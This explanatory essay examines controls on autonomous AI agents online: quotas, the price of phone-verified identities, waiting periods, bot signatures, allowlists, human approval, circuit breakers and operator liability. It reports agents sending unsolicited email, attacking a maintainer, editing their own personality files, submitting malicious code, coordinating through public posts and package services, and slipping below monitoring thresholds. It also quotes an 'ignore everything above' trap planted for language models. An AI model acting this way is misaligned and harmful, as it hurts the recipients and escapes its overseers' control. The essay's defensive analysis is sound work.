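- Captchas, the puzzles meant to keep software out, blocked it from joining several social networks and the newsletter service Substack.
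- GitHub and the forum Hacker News distrusted its network address because the address belonged to a data centre.
- One forum deleted its post because the account was less than seven days old.
- Payment companies and freelance marketplaces would have taken about two days to pay out, which was too late for a 24-hour deadline.

Identity checks never stopped it, but only because other obstacles always came first. The email therefore gives no evidence about whether such checks work.

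Nobody has verified this account. When a reader suggested that a person might be posing as an agent, Schneier said this was possible, but that both emails read like AI writing to him. Even if the account is accurate, it describes an agent with very little money, a short deadline and unusually strict rules. The limits on account age and payment would have stopped mattering within about a week. The obstacles also made it much harder for the agent to earn money than to contact strangers, since its unsolicited email reached Schneier.

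### A quota needs identities that cost something

Quotas can limit messages, page requests or new accounts, and they can be stricter for actions that cause more load. In *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026), Crossref announced a lower limit for searches that return many records from its database of scholarly publications, while requests for a single record keep a higher one.

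The usual way around a quota is to get more identities. Suppose a service allows *q* actions per identity, each identity costs *a*, and the agent has a budget of *B*. It can buy at most *B*/*a* identities, so

number of actions ≤ *qB*/*a*.

If a service allows each identity 50 messages a day and identities cost $5 each, an agent with $20 can buy four identities and send 200 messages a day. If identities are free, the quota doesn't limit the agent's total. A quota on free actions therefore still depends on money, because it only works if the agent must pay for something that the service can count.

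Many platforms check a new account by sending a code to a phone number, and sellers with many SIM cards will receive that code for a fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a study published in Science in December 2025, tracked these fees for more than 500 platforms. The table uses average prices for the year to July 2025 from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. It again assumes a quota of 50 messages a day.

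| Country | Price per verification | Identities for $20 | Messages per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | 4 | 200 |
| Australia | $3.24 | 6 | 300 |
| United States | $0.26 | 76 | 3,800 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | 250 | 12,500 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. A platform that accepts phone numbers from anywhere gains little from those rules, because a buyer can choose a number from the cheapest country.

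A working account actually costs somewhat more. The researchers' attempts to verify fake US Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. If the first seller charged 26 cents per attempt, including failures, each success would cost about $1.24.

The bound also depends on how long the accounts last, because an agent pays for an identity once and can use it every day. If each account survives *d* days, the total is at most *qdB*/*a*. Four accounts at 50 messages a day could send 6,000 messages in 30 days, but only 400 if the platform closed them after two days. Closing abusive accounts quickly can therefore help as much as making accounts expensive.

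Identities on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were nearly free, and nothing effective prevented one person from launching a huge fleet. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz traced the site's 1.5 million agents to roughly 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. A Wiz researcher had registered about 500,000 of the accounts himself, according to The Daily Wire's *Did AI Social Network Moltbook Need Humans After All*, and without those the average would be about 59. Even with a quota of 50 posts a day per account, a person with 59 agents could have made almost 3,000 posts a day.

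### Waiting periods and reputation

A minimum account age delays an agent that opens accounts during a task. It does little against an operator who plans ahead, because registering an account a week early costs nothing extra. Kai Gritun, the self-described agent that opened 103 pull requests within two weeks of joining GitHub, would have started a week later under a seven-day rule.

A service can also require a record of past activity. A developer at Wikimedia suggested treating accounts as new until they are seven days old and have made 1,000 edits. New accounts would get roughly the same limits as anonymous visitors. Making that many useful edits takes real work, but a script could reach the total with trivial edits that volunteers would have to clean up.

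Address reputation is a rating of a network address based on its past behaviour or the kind of network it belongs to. Services can use it to block bulk requests and sign-ups from a data centre before the agent has an account. Agents can get around it with residential proxies, and it can penalise innocent people who share an address with a spammer.

Abusers can also buy trusted accounts. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes sites that sell accounts with an established reputation, and others that sell accounts already past an identity check. The formula still applies to these accounts, with a higher price *a*. A waiting period or an identity check therefore helps against abusers who can pay, but only to the extent that it raises this price.

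### Do honest bots get better treatment?

A site can set limits more accurately if it knows who is sending each request. Web Bot Auth, a method that Cloudflare announced in 2025, lets an agent's software sign its requests with a secret key. The site checks the signature with the matching public key. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a scheme in which an individual user typically directs the agent, while the company hosting it signs its requests.

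Cloudflare requires a verified bot to identify itself honestly and behave acceptably, which includes obeying a site's instructions to crawlers and keeping to a reasonable rate. Verification can help against scraping because a site can limit or block a known sender even when the sender changes address. But a signature proves only where a request came from, so an agent with a valid signature can still post a defamatory article.

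Schneier's correspondent complained that although it declared itself an AI in the first line of everything it posted, sites refused it just as they would refuse a scraper that did not identify itself. It concluded that the web's defences encourage bots to hide.

Some services set lower request limits for clients that don't identify themselves. Wikimedia reported that about 33% of requests to its data services were unidentified, and announced low limits for anonymous requests from March 2026 and higher limits for identified ones from April. Bot accounts approved by a wiki are exempt. Shopify similarly sets its strictest limits for bots that don't sign their requests (*Bots and agents should identify themselves via Web Bot Auth*).

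The complaint is stronger when an agent tries to post something. Pattison and colleagues describe TomWikiAssist, an agent that began editing Wikipedia in March 2026. After volunteers flagged it, the agent identified itself as an AI, and they banned it. The volunteers may have had good reasons, but an operator who heard about the case would see little benefit in having an agent disclose that it is an AI.

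A statement that the author is an AI is a weak basis for special treatment, because any spammer can write one. It also can't help an agent past a sign-up captcha, which appears before the agent has posted anything. A site has a reason to reward the statement if the site can check it and can withdraw something valuable when the agent misbehaves. A signing key with a good record meets both conditions, but a new key doesn't, because the agent can discard it and make another.

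The reward for identifying itself must also be worth more to an agent than concealment. Suppose an identified agent may make 10,000 requests a day and an unidentified account only 500. If accounts cost 10 cents each, an agent can match the higher limit by buying 20 of them for $2. At $5 each, they would cost $100. So raising the price of accounts also gives agents more reason to identify themselves.

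Some sites set traps for bots that don't declare themselves. The second email to Schneier reports a survey of Lemmy, a network of independently run forums. Of 477 forums that responded, 257 required new members to fill in an application, and eight of those forms contained an instruction meant for language models. On the largest forum, the instruction was to ignore everything above and answer a sum. A person skips this line, but a model that follows it reveals that it is a bot. The sender acknowledges that the trick works only on naive models.

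### Restricting where an agent can connect

An operator can also give an agent's computer a list of permitted network destinations and block all others. Such a list would have dealt with Willison's worry that an AI Village agent without an email account could register for webmail somewhere else. It can also prevent scans of strangers' computers, which cost almost nothing. The list works regardless of the agent's budget, but only if it is enforced. In Anthropic's tests, a configuration error left open an internet connection that was supposed to be closed.

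Agents can also do harm on sites they are permitted to use. The UK AI Security Institute gave its agents open internet access so they could download tools. Limiting them to the sites they needed might well have still allowed GitHub, where one agent submitted malicious code to a real project. According to AISI, an agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. OpenAI's agents similarly used an internal package service as a message board.

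A more detailed rule could allow downloads from GitHub but forbid posts and pull requests. AISI has already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber tests. It will also require staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. These changes are still untested against agents like those in the July incident.

Restrictions of this kind suit narrow jobs best. An agent that updates one company's website needs few destinations, but the operator of a research assistant can't predict which sites will be useful. The operator could let the assistant read any site but post only to approved ones. That would have prevented most of the harmful messages described earlier, but the agent could still scrape a small site until the server failed.

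### Asking a person first

If an operator must approve an agent's first contact with any stranger, the operator has a chance to stop an unwanted thank-you note or an attack on a maintainer before it goes out.

Approval also takes the operator's time. At one minute per message, checking the roughly 300 emails that the AI Village agents attempted in two weeks would have taken five hours, and checking the 4,000 personal messages in the $20 example would take 67 hours. At $30 an hour, a minute of the operator's time is worth 50 cents, which is 100 times the cost of generating the message and six times the value of the recipient's ten seconds. Requiring approval would therefore make bulk mailing very unattractive, provided the operator reads the messages.

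People who approve many messages may stop reading them carefully. In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people checking its actions. Reading a message isn't always enough either, since the false claim that Heifer International had validated the AI Village tool would have looked harmless to anyone who didn't check it. Approval also doesn't protect against an operator who wants to do harm.

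*Safe and Ethical Open-Source Agent Architectures* (Di Maio, 2026) proposes interrupting the operator less often. The agent would pause and notify the operator once it had contacted the same person or organisation a set number of times within a set period. The paper is a discussion draft for community groups at the web standards body W3C, not W3C's official position. The rule would catch an agent that pesters someone, but it would miss harm done by a first message.

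### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts or slows activity that rises suddenly, as a stock exchange suspends trading when prices fall too fast. Tomašev and colleagues propose a tiered version for markets where agents trade with one another.

1. Software monitors signs of trouble, such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents or one group taking an unusual share of resources.
2. If a measure crosses its threshold, the system first acts on the agents or part of the market responsible, by raising their transaction costs or limiting their requests.
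3. In a more serious case, it pauses all non-essential activity by every agent in the market.
4. A halt triggers an analysis of the cause. Full activity resumes once the anomaly has been classified and, if necessary, contained.

A breaker could work very well on a chain of automatic replies. In the earlier example with an average of 1.5 replies per message, a breaker set at 50 messages would trip in the eighth round, while a shared $20 budget would last until the 18th. A breaker could also slow a scraper before a small server fails.

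But an agent can do a lot of harm without a sudden rise in activity. If the threshold is 50 messages an hour, an agent that sends 49 an hour can send 1,176 a day. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below fixed thresholds, so they recommend thresholds that change and that agents can't see. The drawback is that operators of honest agents can't see them either.

A daily quota helps against slow, steady activity. The Wikimedia developer suggested limits of about 100,000 requests an hour and 240,000 a day for established users. A user could work at full speed for 2.4 hours, but could average only 10,000 requests an hour over a whole day.

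A breaker that monitors each agent separately can also miss harm that many agents cause together. If 100 agents each send three messages to the same person, none exceeds a limit of five, but the person receives 300. Di Maio proposes counting messages by target at a gateway, the software through which the agents reach the outside world. If one target received too many, the gateway would pause the agents and alert their owners. This works only for agents that share a gateway, so Di Maio also suggests an emergency signal across the whole network. He leaves open who should have the authority to send it.

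A breaker must also be out of the agent's reach. MJ Rathbun, for example, could edit the file that defined its personality. Di Maio would store the limits where the agent can't change them, and require the owner to confirm any change through a channel the agent can't use.

AISI plans to monitor tests live and to flag or block actions outside the assigned task. Unlike a breaker that counts messages, this monitoring might catch a single malicious pull request.

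AISI has not yet shown how well its new monitoring works, and the tiered breakers are only a proposal. Tomašev and colleagues designed them for markets separated from the open internet, and acknowledge that many of their measures still need development. False alarms could also do harm. During a power cut, an electricity company's support agent might answer 20 times as many customers as usual, and a breaker could shut it down when people needed it most.

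### Making the operator liable

Liability makes the operator pay for harm after it happens. Unlike a quota, it can depend on how much damage an act did, so in principle it covers both a burst of spam and a single defamatory post. It also gives the operator a reason to adopt the other controls.

The effect of liability depends on how likely the operator is to have to pay. The bulk mailing in the $20 example wasted about $16,700 worth of other people's time. If the sender expected to gain $50 and had a 1% chance of having to pay for all the harm, the expected penalty would be $167, more than the gain. At a 0.1% chance, it would be about $17, less than the gain. The true chance may be lower still, because no recipient would sue over eight cents of lost time.

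A victim with a large loss has more reason to sue, but must find the operator. Scott Shambaugh would have had difficulty suing the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun because the operator was anonymous. The operator also denies ordering the agent's attack on him, so liability would have given them a reason to supervise the agent only if it covered actions they never requested.

Tomašev and colleagues would require each agent in their market, including agents created by other agents, to have a cryptographic identity linked to its owner's verified legal identity. They acknowledge that tracing harm through a long chain of agents can be hard, and suggest company law as a model, since a firm can be liable as a single entity. They also propose insurance with higher premiums for riskier agents. An insurer could refuse to cover an agent without proper controls, which would press its operator to add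 them before anyone was hurt.

Existing law is unclear even on whether an agent may use a site. According to Pattison and colleagues, a preliminary injunction in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity points towards a rule that an agent needs permission from both its user and the platform. The case is unresolved. Under such a rule, a platform could sue an operator for access it had forbidden, but a person who received a harmful message would need some other legal claim.

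### Who bears the cost of these controls?

An operator can restrict an agent's destinations, require approval and install a circuit breaker without asking anyone else for identification. Careless and malicious operators are the least likely to do so. Sites can impose quotas and identity checks on those operators, but these controls also affect people and agents that have done nothing wrong.

One drawback is the loss of privacy. Requiring photo ID for SIM cards makes fake accounts more expensive, but every honest customer must then show ID too. An agent that names its owner at each site also leaves a record of what that person reads. Pattison and colleagues suggest that where a person could browse anonymously, an agent should be able to prove that someone authorised it without revealing who. The site then couldn't tell whether a hundred agents belonged to one person, so the quota would work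 only if whoever issued the proofs limited how many each person could get.

Small operators may also struggle to get their agents accepted. Agent Community, which has launched its own verification project, accepts that Cloudflare's programme is useful to Cloudflare's customers, but objects that it requires an application and a minimum volume of traffic, and removes inactive bots. An agent that one person uses twice a month might never qualify, however well it behaves. Shopify accepts signatures from bots that have not enrolled with Cloudflare, which avoids that problem, but each site must then decide how far to trust an unfamiliar key.

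Waiting periods and address reputation checks also hinder people who want to stay anonymous. Someone who opens an account to report wrongdoing at work may need to post the same day and may be using Tor, which hides where traffic comes from, for protection. That person's new account and suspicious address look much like an agent's.

These controls can also increase the power of large platforms. Pattison and colleagues worry that a platform could block rival agents to promote its own and claim it did so for security. Their disclosure rule would at least let users object or leave. Tomašev and colleagues see a similar danger in their own proposal, because whoever captured the central system could disable its safeguards or turn them against others. A small forum that requires a week's wait has little power over anyone, but when thousands of sites follow one company's list, a single mistake by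 that company could shut an honest agent out of much of the web.
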